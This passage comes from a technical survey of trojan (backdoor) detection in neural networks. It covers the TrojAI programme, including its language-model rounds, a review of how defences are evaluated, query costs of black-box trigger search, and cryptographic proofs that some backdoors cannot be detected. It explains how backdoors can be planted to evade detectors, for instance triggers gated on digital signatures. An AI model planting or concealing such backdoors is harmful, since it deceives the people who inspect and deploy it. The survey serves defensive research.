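The most extensive series of shared tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. Contracted research teams developed detectors over successive challenge rounds, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

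TrojAI produced 19,264 models for its rounds, about half of them trojaned. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered object detection, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, ran the tests. Each round had up to three sets of models. Teams could download the labeled training set, then package their detector as a self-contained program, which the laboratory ran offline on a hidden test set. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. The laboratory kept a third set in reserve to check whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the test set.

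TrojAI's organisers did not send the hidden models to the teams, because they wanted to test automatic detectors and a person could have studied each model by hand. The detectors did have access to the models' weights, so TrojAI did not test black-box inspection. In later rounds, the organisers gave out fewer example models, in some cases just one clean and one trojaned.

#### Scoring

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the detector gives a probability that the model is trojaned, and the penalty is

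−ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The final score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and teams had to get below about half of that, 0.345, to beat an early round.

This measure penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten and always 99.9% sure. Each correct answer has a loss of 0.001 and the one mistake has a loss of 6.9, so the average is 0.69, the same as for guessing. If the detector gives the same verdicts but limits its confidence to 90%, each correct answer has a loss of 0.105 and the mistake has a loss of 2.3. The average falls to 0.325, which is low enough to beat the round.

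Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure. AUROC is a sensible measure for comparing detectors, but a user who has to act on a verdict still needs a reliable probability or a well-chosen threshold.

#### How well detectors carried over

The organisers tested detectors from each of three image classification rounds, held in 2020 and 2021, on the models from the other two. Many detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. Some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds, probably because those teams had seen more kinds of model by then.

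Within a round, detectors often scored better on the training models than on the hidden ones. One team's early entries to the February 2021 round did very well on the training set and poorly on the test set. Its next entry did worse on the training set but well enough on the test set to pass the round. Scores on the test set were not much better than scores on the reserve set, so teams don't seem to have used their repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

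The organisers also examined which properties of a model affected 14 of the better detectors in the February 2021 round. Architecture changed detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. This is consistent with MNTD's failure on unfamiliar architectures, because TrojAI teams had probably seen the same architectures among the roughly 1,000 training models for that round. The detectors were more sensitive to how reliably the trojan worked on triggered images, and made more mistakes when it was less reliable.

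Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these effects is thin. They had results for about 300 of the roughly 900 million models possible under the settings they considered.

The organisers trained each trojaned model from scratch when they could. If they had fine-tuned copies of one public model, the weights would have stayed close to the original's, so a detector could have subtracted the original weights and looked for odd changes. Methods that reconstruct triggers, by contrast, did better on models trained from scratch. Training the language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the organisers fine-tuned existing ones.

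#### False alarms

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A detector that looks for unexpected errors will also flag clean models that are inaccurate or have natural triggers. The organisers tried to prevent this by making the models accurate and training them to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. This makes the test a fairer measure of trojan detection, but a buyer's models may be less accurate or less robust, and so could cause more false alarms.

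#### Perfect scores on language models

In a language-model round in April 2024, the best entries from four teams had an AUROC of 1.0, but the trojans in that round were unusually easy to find. Each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and fine-tuning had made the model memorise the phrase. For example, one model always continued "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. An inspector with black-box access could also notice this, especially if the API returns token probabilities.

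The round also included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the same four detectors on 12 of the models they had trained whose trojans fell short of this threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing.

Weaker trojans did not cause the same problem in an earlier round, on question answering. The organisers re-ran every entry on models that had failed the round's minimum for trojan performance, and the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. So weak trojans are not always harder to detect, but a test that leaves them out cannot show whether a detector would find them. Attackers may accept a weak trojan if they can try the trigger many times.

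Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially on larger models. They still describe large language model security as unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Techniques that worked on images also needed extensive work before they could be used on text.

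### The 2025 review of defence evaluation

Outside TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge, most defences have been tested only by their developers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers run these tests. They collected papers on trojan defences published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. Adding STRIP and one other defence that researchers often use for comparison brought the total to 183 papers.

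The review covers every kind of defence, including those that clean the training data or repair the weights. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, as black-box detectors do.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. Most papers used visible triggers, and few tested clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. The five most common attacks in these tests all date from 2021 or earlier.

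About 42% of the papers didn't consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. This omission matters because attackers who know how a detector works can often lower its performance. Many papers also didn't report how the defence affects a clean model, and only about 5% reported how long it takes to run.

Abad and colleagues then re-tested 16 defences with publicly available code. They used three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four architectures, five attacks, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

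Many defences worked on digits but failed on ImageNet-1K, where they either left the trojan active or ruined the model's accuracy. Only Meta-Sift did well on ImageNet-1K, cutting the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, clean accuracy with Meta-Sift averaged only about 12%.

Abad and colleagues' result for SCALE-UP, the input-level detector that multiplies pixel values, is the most relevant to black-box inspection. They measured how often the trojan still worked on CIFAR-100 with SCALE-UP in place, averaged over the attacks and architectures.

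| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate with SCALE-UP | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 62.2% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 55.5% |

These are poor results for a detector that did well on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests. Some of the increase from row to row is probably because the trojans work more reliably when the attacker poisons more data. The threshold may also have contributed to the poor results. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. An owner with some clean images could choose a better threshold, but someone who ran the downloaded code as it is would get results more like these.

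A smaller experiment tested three model-level detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten trojaned models. The detectors caught ordinary patch trojans but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, when the attack succeeded. This suggests that the lack of clean-label tests hides a weakness. But the sample was small, and none of the three detectors works from queries alone. The review did not re-test AEVA, B3D, MNTD or DeBackdoor, so it does not show how well they would do on ImageNet-1K.

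Results can also vary between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, using a patch trojan on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A single run may therefore make a defence look more effective than it usually is.

### From a test score to a verdict on one model

About half of the models in TrojAI were trojaned. The share among models that people download or buy is unknown but probably much smaller. If so, an alarm from the same detector is more likely to be false there than in TrojAI.

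Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is trojaned, and that a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Its verdicts on 100,000 models would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. In a test where half the models are trojaned, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of trojaned models.

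An alarm still raises the chance that the model is trojaned from 0.1% to nearly 2%, which may justify a slower, more thorough inspection. If the detector clears the model, the chance falls to about 1 in 19,000.

To be right in half of its alarms, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%. Most tests are far too small to establish this. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 clean models for each attack. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold raises no false alarms on 30 clean models. If its true false positive rate is q, and the models are independent, the chance of this result is

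(1 − q)³⁰

With q = 0.1, the chance is about 4%. A perfect record on 30 models is therefore unlikely at a rate of 10%, but not at rates much below that. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes the chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The detector could thus wrongly flag almost one clean model in ten, and the researchers would have no strong evidence against it.

The TrojAI round with four perfect scores had only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on how often a detector would flag a clean model, so the scores are weak evidence about false alarms. They are good evidence that the detectors could recognise those trojans, because a detector that ranked six clean and six trojaned models at random would place every trojaned model above every clean one only once in 924 attempts.

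Even if a detector raises no false alarms, a test needs about 300 clean models to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,150 to show that it is below 0.095%. TrojAI's largest round had 1,008 hidden models, about half of them clean if it followed the programme's usual balance. The calculation also assumes that the clean models in the test are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. Researchers usually train their clean models with the same few architectures and datasets, so even 3,150 could miss the kinds of clean model that cause false alarms elsewhere.

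## How many queries does it take to find an unknown trigger?

The number of queries depends on how rare working triggers are and how much each of the model's answers reveals about them. A blind search can take hundreds of millions of queries. Because practical detectors don't search blindly, they can manage with a few million or fewer on a ten-class image classifier.

### Random search

The simplest method is to draw candidate triggers at random and test each one on several inputs. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries are enough. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The chance that L random candidates all miss is (1 − ρ)ᴸ. To keep this below δ/2, the inspector needs

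L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)

The other half of δ covers mistakes in judging the candidates. The inspector tries each candidate on r inputs and accepts it if the share that gets the target label reaches a threshold. The number of inputs needed is

r = (1/(2η²)) · ln(4L/δ)

The margin η expresses an assumption that no candidate's true success rate is within η of the threshold. With a threshold of 75% and η = 0.2, for example, every working trigger succeeds on at least 95% of inputs and every other candidate on at most 55%.

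Suppose one candidate in a million works (ρ = 10⁻⁶) and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then

L = 10⁶ × ln 40 ≈ 3.7 million candidates

r = 12.5 × ln(4L/0.05) ≈ 244 inputs for each

L × r ≈ 900 million queries

This many queries is enough, but an inspector could use fewer. Most candidates probably fail on nearly every input, so the inspector could drop them after a few queries instead of testing all 244 inputs, but the search would still have to go through millions of candidates. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.5% raises L only from 3.7 million to 6 million, whereas making working triggers ten times rarer raises it tenfold.

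*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) reaches a similar figure for an inspector who draws whole inputs at random. If one input in a million activates the trojan, the inspector needs a million queries on average to find one, and about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding one.

Srivastava proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers helps little if the triggering inputs are scattered at random and the model behaves normally on all others. Each new query then has the same one-in-a-million chance of finding a trigger, whatever the inspector has already learned, so a 95% chance of success still takes at least 950,000 queries.

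Finding an unknown trigger takes more queries for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, phrases of three tokens. Trying each phrase once at 1,000 queries a second would take about 4,000 years. Hughes and colleagues avoided this search by trying only single tokens.

### Why practical methods need fewer queries

A trojan usually responds to more triggers than the one the attacker planted, so it takes far fewer random draws to find one that works. Suppose the trigger is a 4×4 patch of black and white pixels somewhere in a 32×32 image. There are 65,536 such patterns and 841 places to put them, or 55 million candidates. If only the planted pattern in the planted place works, the formula for L gives about 203 million random draws. If the pattern works anywhere in the image, this falls to 242,000. If the trojan also tolerates one wrong pixel, 17 patterns work, and about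 14,000 draws are enough.

Real trojans often do tolerate this kind of variation. Dong and colleagues tried every pixel position in five CIFAR-10 classifiers with one-pixel triggers, and many positions besides the planted one gave a high attack success rate. *UNICORN* (2023), a method for reconstructing several kinds of trigger, also reports that a trigger similar to the planted one can activate the trojan.

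Hwang and Seok searched for triggers in CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the target label known in advance. Each candidate was a set of white pixels within an 8×8 region, which allows 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) candidates. The search started with 16 random candidates, then mostly changed one pixel at a time in the most promising ones. Testing each candidate took 96 queries.

The table shows how often the search found a trigger that worked on at least 90% of images. The GRASP and BELT+ attacks make a trojan less tolerant of changes to its trigger.

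| Queries | Ordinary patch trojan | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 89.2% | 7.5% | 0% |

The first row covers only the 16 random candidates. They succeeded 10.8% of the time, so roughly one random candidate in 140 must have worked on the ordinary trojans. By the last row, the search had tested only 341 candidates. The other two columns show the results when the attacker removes this tolerance. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same classifiers, so it may do worse on others.

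Class probabilities also reduce the number of queries, because they can show that a candidate is close to working. In an ideal case, each correct pixel in the 4×4 patch would raise the probability of the target label. The inspector could then start from any pattern, flip each of the 16 pixels once and keep the changes that helped. That takes 17 candidates instead of as many as 65,536. In practice, some pixels matter only in combination, so B3D and DeBackdoor need many more candidates. AEVA gets similar information from labels alone by working with images close to the decision boundary.

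The staged random search that Le Roux and colleagues borrowed from rare-event simulation also relies on partial success. If each stage tests 1,000 candidates and one in ten passes, the search would find a one-in-a-million trigger after 6,000 candidates instead of 3.7 million.

A narrow trigger template rules out most candidates before the search begins, but it helps only if the actual trigger fits it. DeBackdoor, for example, needed only a tenth as many steps for warps as for patches.

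### What the published detectors cost

The AEVA, B3D and DeBackdoor papers do not give a total number of queries, but two of them report enough settings to calculate a rough minimum. The last column is for a classifier with ten classes.

| Search | Settings | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| AEVA | 40 images per class, 200 queries per gradient estimate | 720,000 |
| B3D | 50 masks and 50 patterns per step, each tested on a batch of images | Unknown |
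| DeBackdoor, patches | 10,000 steps per label, 32 images per step | 3.2 million |
| DeBackdoor, warps | 1,000 steps per label, 32 images per step | 320,000 |

AEVA's minimum query count is based on ten candidate labels, nine other classes for each label, 40 images per class and 200 queries per image. This count includes only one gradient estimate per image, but AEVA improves each perturbation over several steps, so the real total is probably several times higher.

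Dong and colleagues ran the B3D search until it converged and did not report the batch size or the number of steps. They got similar results with anywhere from 20 to 100 samples, so an inspector could probably manage with fewer than the 50 they used.

The number of queries DeBackdoor needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. For AEVA, it grows with the square of the number of classes, because for each label AEVA also takes images from every other class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AEVA would need 318 million queries to make one gradient estimate per image. Guo and colleagues found that images from only eight classes were enough to detect most of the trojans, which would cut this to about 13 million.

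Millions of queries are practical when the inspector runs the model on their own hardware. Popovic and colleagues took 66 seconds on a single graphics card to search for a patch for one CIFAR-10 label. Searching all ten labels through an API that answers 100 queries a second would take about nine hours, and the vendor might charge for each query or notice the unusual traffic.

### Two families of models that look equally hard

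These counts describe particular methods, and a better method might need fewer queries. Hwang and Seok study the minimum number any method would need if the model returns only a label. They prove that neither how well each trigger works nor how varied the model's answers are is enough to determine this minimum.

In the proof, an inspector faces one of H possible models and knows in advance how each would answer every query. There are H candidate triggers, and each works on exactly one model. A query puts one candidate on a fixed image and returns the model's label. The inspector must name the working trigger, which here is equivalent to identifying the model.

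Hwang and Seok construct two such families, called FAST and SLOW. Every trigger has the same success rate on the corresponding model in both families. Every query also returns each label for the same number of models. The families differ only in which models return which non-target label.

Of the 24 possible models, the 16 numbered 0 to 15 account for the difference. Eight of the candidates each split this group in half, getting label 1 from eight of the models and label 2 from the other eight. The remaining eight models give other labels, so one query distinguishes them from the 16.

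In FAST, each split follows one binary digit of the model's number. Label 1 stands for the digit 0, and label 2 stands for the digit 1. Model 13 is 1101 in binary, so if the inspector reads the digits from right to left, the four queries return labels 2, 1, 2 and 2. These answers identify model 13, and the inspector can name its trigger without having tried it.

In SLOW, the splits are just as even but nearly identical. Each split separates models 0–7 from models 8–15, except that one model from each half gives the other half's label. The first query rules out half of the 16 models, but later answers mostly repeat what the inspector already knows. The table shows how many models remain possible after each query, assuming the hidden model is one of the 16 and the answers in SLOW are the least helpful possible.

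| Queries made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 24 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| SLOW | 24 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

FAST thus takes 4 queries and SLOW takes 7, and no method can guarantee success with fewer. If the inspector learns only whether the target label appeared, both families take 23, because each failed trigger rules out only one model and the inspector may have to try all but one.

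Non-target labels help because a wrong trigger can still provide information by changing the model's answer. Suppose the target label is "speed limit", and a wrong trigger on a stop sign might make some of the possible models answer "warning" while the others still answer "stop". Seeing which answer the tested model gives rules out many of the possible models at once.

The gap widens as the family grows. FAST needs log₂(2H/3) queries, so doubling the number of models adds only one query. SLOW needs H/3 − 1, so doubling the number of models roughly doubles the number of queries. With 1,536 possible models, FAST needs 10 queries and SLOW needs 511. Without the non-target labels, either family would need 1,535. Even with a 5% chance of failure allowed, SLOW would still need at least 486.

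The gap also remains when the inspector doesn't have to identify the model exactly. In a variant where two triggers work on each model, 24 models take 3 queries in the fast family and 4 in the slow one. With 1,536 models, the fast family takes 9 queries and the slow one takes 256.

### The check with trained networks

Hwang and Seok then tested whether real networks could behave like the models in the proof. They trained 168 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one FAST and one SLOW for each model in families of 12, 24 and 48. The candidate triggers were 4×4 black-and-white patterns in the bottom right corner.

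They put every candidate on one fixed test image and compared each classifier's answer with the one the proof requires. All 6,048 answers matched. They also tested the triggers on 9,000 other images. Each classifier had exactly one working trigger, which succeeded at least 99.97% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was at least 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean network they started from.

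Because the answers match exactly, the minimum numbers of queries carry over to these classifiers, as long as the inspector uses that fixed image.

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, target label or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The experiment shows that such networks can exist, but it gives little reason to expect them in practice. The researchers trained each classifier to give a prescribed label for every candidate in the list, whereas an attacker usually trains a model to respond to one trigger. In their search for white-pixel triggers, where the trojans were more ordinary, using non-target labels made little difference. After 32,768 queries, the search succeeded on ordinary patch trojans 89.2% of the time with those labels and 86.7% without them. On GRASP, it did slightly worse with them. Another search method might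 make better use of the labels.

### What a known family leaves out

The inspector in the proof has a list of possible models and a table of their answers, which a real inspector does not have. The inspector in the proof also knows the target label and has a short list of candidate triggers that is certain to include a working one. Without this knowledge, four queries would reveal almost nothing about an unfamiliar classifier. The result for SLOW is more relevant in practice because an inspector who knew less about the same family could not guarantee success with fewer queries.

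Every model in the two families is trojaned, so the theorem is about finding a trigger, not deciding whether one exists. An inspector examining a model that might be clean would also have to decide when to stop looking.

The theorem counts only queries and ignores the computation between them, which can also be a serious obstacle. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network has a patch trigger that forces the target label on every possible input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a standard type of unit. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works in every case, and theorists believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer the trigger question efficiently for every such network, even with full access to the weights. This is a worst-case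 result, however, and a typical trojaned classifier may be much easier to analyse.

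## Are there trojans that no black-box test can find?

If standard cryptography is secure, an attacker who controls the whole model can plant a trojan that no efficient tester could find through queries, even if the tester knows exactly how such trojans work. A separate theorem shows that no detector works against every possible attacker, however much computing power the detector has. But neither result shows that black-box tests can't find the trojans attackers usually plant by poisoning training data.

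### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a detector could work without assuming anything about the attacker. In their setup, a developer has N clean training examples drawn from a distribution P₀, and an attacker may replace a share γ of them with examples from a different distribution, P_b. A coin toss decides whether the developer trains the model on the clean set or the altered one, and the detector has to determine which was used.

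The detector's risk is its chance of being wrong:

R = ½ · P(it flags a clean model) + ½ · P(it clears a trojaned model)

Guessing has a risk of 0.5. To be reliable at level α, a detector must have a risk of at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

Nobody could detect altered data that is almost identical to clean data, so Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs in which the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. With β = 0.001 they hardly overlap, so detection seems easy.

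The detector in the main theorem also has the complete training set and knows P₀ exactly, which is far more information than a black-box inspector has. Querying a model cannot reveal more about its training data than the data itself does, so any limit on this detector also applies to a black-box inspector.

Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is an attacker against whom it does no better than guessing. If there are K possible examples, a risk of α requires a training set of at least

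N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) )

For large K, this is roughly √(βK · ln(1/(2α))).

The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose there are a billion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a list of a million at random and draws the altered examples only from that list. A detector that doesn't know the list can only notice that some examples repeat too often. If none repeat, the altered set looks exactly like a clean one. For a list of M examples, this gives

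R ≥ ½ · e^(−N²/(M − N))

for at least one possible list. With M = 1,000,000, the risk is at least 0.495 for 100 training examples and at least 0.18 for 1,000. This holds even if the attacker replaces the whole training set.

A detector with access to the list would do far better. If the attacker had replaced every example, the detector could check a single example against the list and be wrong only 0.05% of the time. The detector in the theorem fails because it has no information about the attacker, and more computing power would not help.

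For a risk of 10% and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples and a set of census records would need more than a billion. The requirement is modest only for very small datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers, where the formula gives about 60.

### When the statistical test can succeed

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. Their detector counts how often each example appears in the training set and compares this with how often it should appear. Its risk is below α whenever

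α > 2K · exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / K² )

Suppose there are ten possible examples, the attacker replaces 10% of the training set, and β is again 0.001. Then about 26,500 training examples are enough for a risk of 10%. With 1,000 possible examples, the formula gives about 500 million training examples.

A detector can also succeed if it recognises unfamiliar data well. Pichler and colleagues prove that wherever this can be learned from clean examples, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one given the attacker's distribution.

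They conclude that trying to design a universal detector is "an exercise in futility", and that a detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker or the data. They extend the impossibility result to input-level detection. Published detectors already rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data, though these are not always stated.

The theorem is a good reason to state these assumptions, but weak evidence that any harmful trojan is hidden. In the proof, every combination of image and label is equally likely in the clean data, so a classifier has nothing to learn. The attacker's data is also drawn from a shorter list of ordinary clean examples, and a model trained on it need not do anything harmful. A real trojan has to make the model respond to a trigger, and most detectors look for this response.

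Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a harmful attack that evades detection. Their detector examines training data along a single direction, and an attacker who knows the direction alters the data in a way that doesn't show along it. The altered data shifted the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector found nothing unusual in 150 examples, about half of them altered. The attack relies on knowing the detector, and a detector this narrow is unusually easy to fool.

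### Trojans that need a digital signature

The computational result concerns what a tester can find in a reasonable time. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a trojan in the classifier, which the bank can test as much as it likes before using it. The company then sells applicants advice on how to change a few details so that the bank approves their loan.

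Let h be a model from the normal training procedure and h̃ a trojaned one. The trojan is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient tester A that can only send queries, the difference

| P(A flags h̃) − P(A flags h) |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting similar to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. The tester's true positive rate is then almost the same as its false positive rate, so its AUROC is about 0.5. White-box undetectability has the same definition, except that the tester also has the model's full description, including its weights.

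Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use digital signatures to prove that black-box tests cannot detect some trojans. Software companies use such signatures to show that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable amount of time.

Suppose a trojan activates only when the input contains a valid signature. On every other input, the trojaned model gives exactly the same answer as the clean one. A tester therefore has no evidence of the trojan until one of its queries happens to contain a valid signature, so

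| P(A flags h̃) − P(A flags h) | ≤ P(A sends a valid signature)

Any tester that could reliably find this trojan could also forge signatures. The best known attacks on a signature scheme of ordinary strength take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

Methods such as B3D and AEVA cannot shorten this search, because an almost correct signature is still invalid and the model's output does not show how close it was.

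The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, the result applies to every training procedure.

The trojan also has a property that helps the attacker, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicability. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. For example, an inspector who caught a triggered loan application could resubmit it as evidence, but could not use it to work out how to trigger the trojan with a different application.

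An inspector with the weights may be able to see that the model contains a signature check, but still could not activate the trojan. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trojan in one simple type of network can be undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data, if certain problems in cryptography are hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks that developers deliberately scramble before release, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to a class of deep networks with a random first layer.

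The statistical and computational results have different causes, so different things would help the inspector.

| | Pichler and colleagues | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Part of the training data | The whole model |
| What the inspector has | The training data and the exact clean distribution | Queries |
| Would unlimited computing power help? | No | Yes |
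| Would knowing the attacker's method help? | Yes | No, without the secret key |

### Which real trojans could be this well hidden?

An attacker who only poisons training data doesn't control exactly what the network learns, and usually leaves extra working triggers that an inspector could find. Neither theorem covers these imprecise trojans. The tests of AEVA, B3D and DeBackdoor are better evidence about them, and show that queries often find triggers that are small patches.

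Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that data poisoning probably doesn't meet their definition of undetectable, based on earlier defences that look for statistical traces of poisoned data. Those defences use more than queries, so they are weaker evidence that black-box inspection would work. Attackers can also make a poisoned trojan respond to fewer triggers, and no theorem establishes how well hidden such a trojan could become.

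The signature result matters most when an API vendor is dishonest. The vendor controls everything that happens between query and answer, and the customer cannot even check that a neural network produced the answer. Someone who downloads the model has a better chance of finding the trojan, because the signature check must be somewhere in the file.

The kind of input matters too. An attacker can send an exact file or text to an API, but a camera photographs a road sign from a different angle and in different light each time. These variations would break a signature that must be correct in every detail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say a modified version could tolerate some noise, but they do not test it on photographs.

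### Removing a trojan without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an owner could remove an undetectable trojan. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The methods need only query access to the suspect model, and some also use correctly labelled examples from another source.

Many models can have the same high accuracy, and an attacker picks one that is wrong where it suits them. A secure method turns any sufficiently accurate model into nearly the same clean one, so the answers barely depend on which model the supplier delivered.

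Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, and the owner wants the output for a particular input x*, which may contain a trigger. The method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on those, and extrapolates to x* without ever running the model on x* itself. If the inputs are 6 and 8 units from x* on the same side and the model outputs 22 and 26, the output rises by 2 per unit. The correct output at x* should therefore be 22 − 6 × 2 = 10, even if the attacker has set the model to output 50 there.

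The two inputs are related, but each on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. An attacker can corrupt only a small share of this space without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so neither query is likely to reach a corrupted input. The method repeats the process with new inputs and takes the median, which removes the effect of an occasional bad answer. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many values an input has.

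Small errors are a bigger problem because the method amplifies them. In the example, an error of 0.1 in each answer can become 0.7 at x*. The amplification grows with n, the number of input values. The theorem requires the model's usual error to be at most 1/(20n) of the error the owner will accept, which is 1/61,440 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A refined version reduces the amplification and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster.

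Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to build a complete clean model when the inputs are lists of yes/no values. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a certain group of values has an odd or even number of yeses. The method requires every parity that matters in the true function to have a weight of at least τ. The owner queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, and the attacker cannot change this list without lowering the model's accuracy too far. The owner then estimates the weights from correctly labelled examples instead of taking them from the suspect model.

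This version covers shallow decision trees, among other functions, but it also needs a very accurate model. With 128 yes/no values and trees up to seven levels deep, τ is 1/64. The suspect model's error rate must then be at most (τ/12)², or about one mistake in 590,000 inputs.

The owner can check the model's accuracy with labelled examples, but the other conditions are harder to meet. All these versions assume that inputs are spread evenly over the input space and that the true labels are close to a known kind of simple function. Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible images, and there is no reason to think that the label "stop sign" is close to a linear function of pixel values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

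They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the true labels have no pattern, for example, the model's answer on one input gives no information about any other. The owner then gains no more from queries than from the same number of labelled examples, so they might as well train a new model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed a defence that needs less knowledge of the task. It averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, so a small change to the input cannot change the result much. This works only if the trigger is smaller than the noise, and the average stays accurate only if the true answers change smoothly between inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that the attacker could corrupt every input near a chosen one, which would make the average wrong too. Their own methods avoid this by querying inputs from the whole input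 space, not just those near x*.

### Recognising a triggered input when it arrives

The signature result is about finding a trojan before anyone uses it. Recognising a triggered input is a different task, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when it is possible. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
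2. Chance selects an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description, so this is white-box access. The result depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

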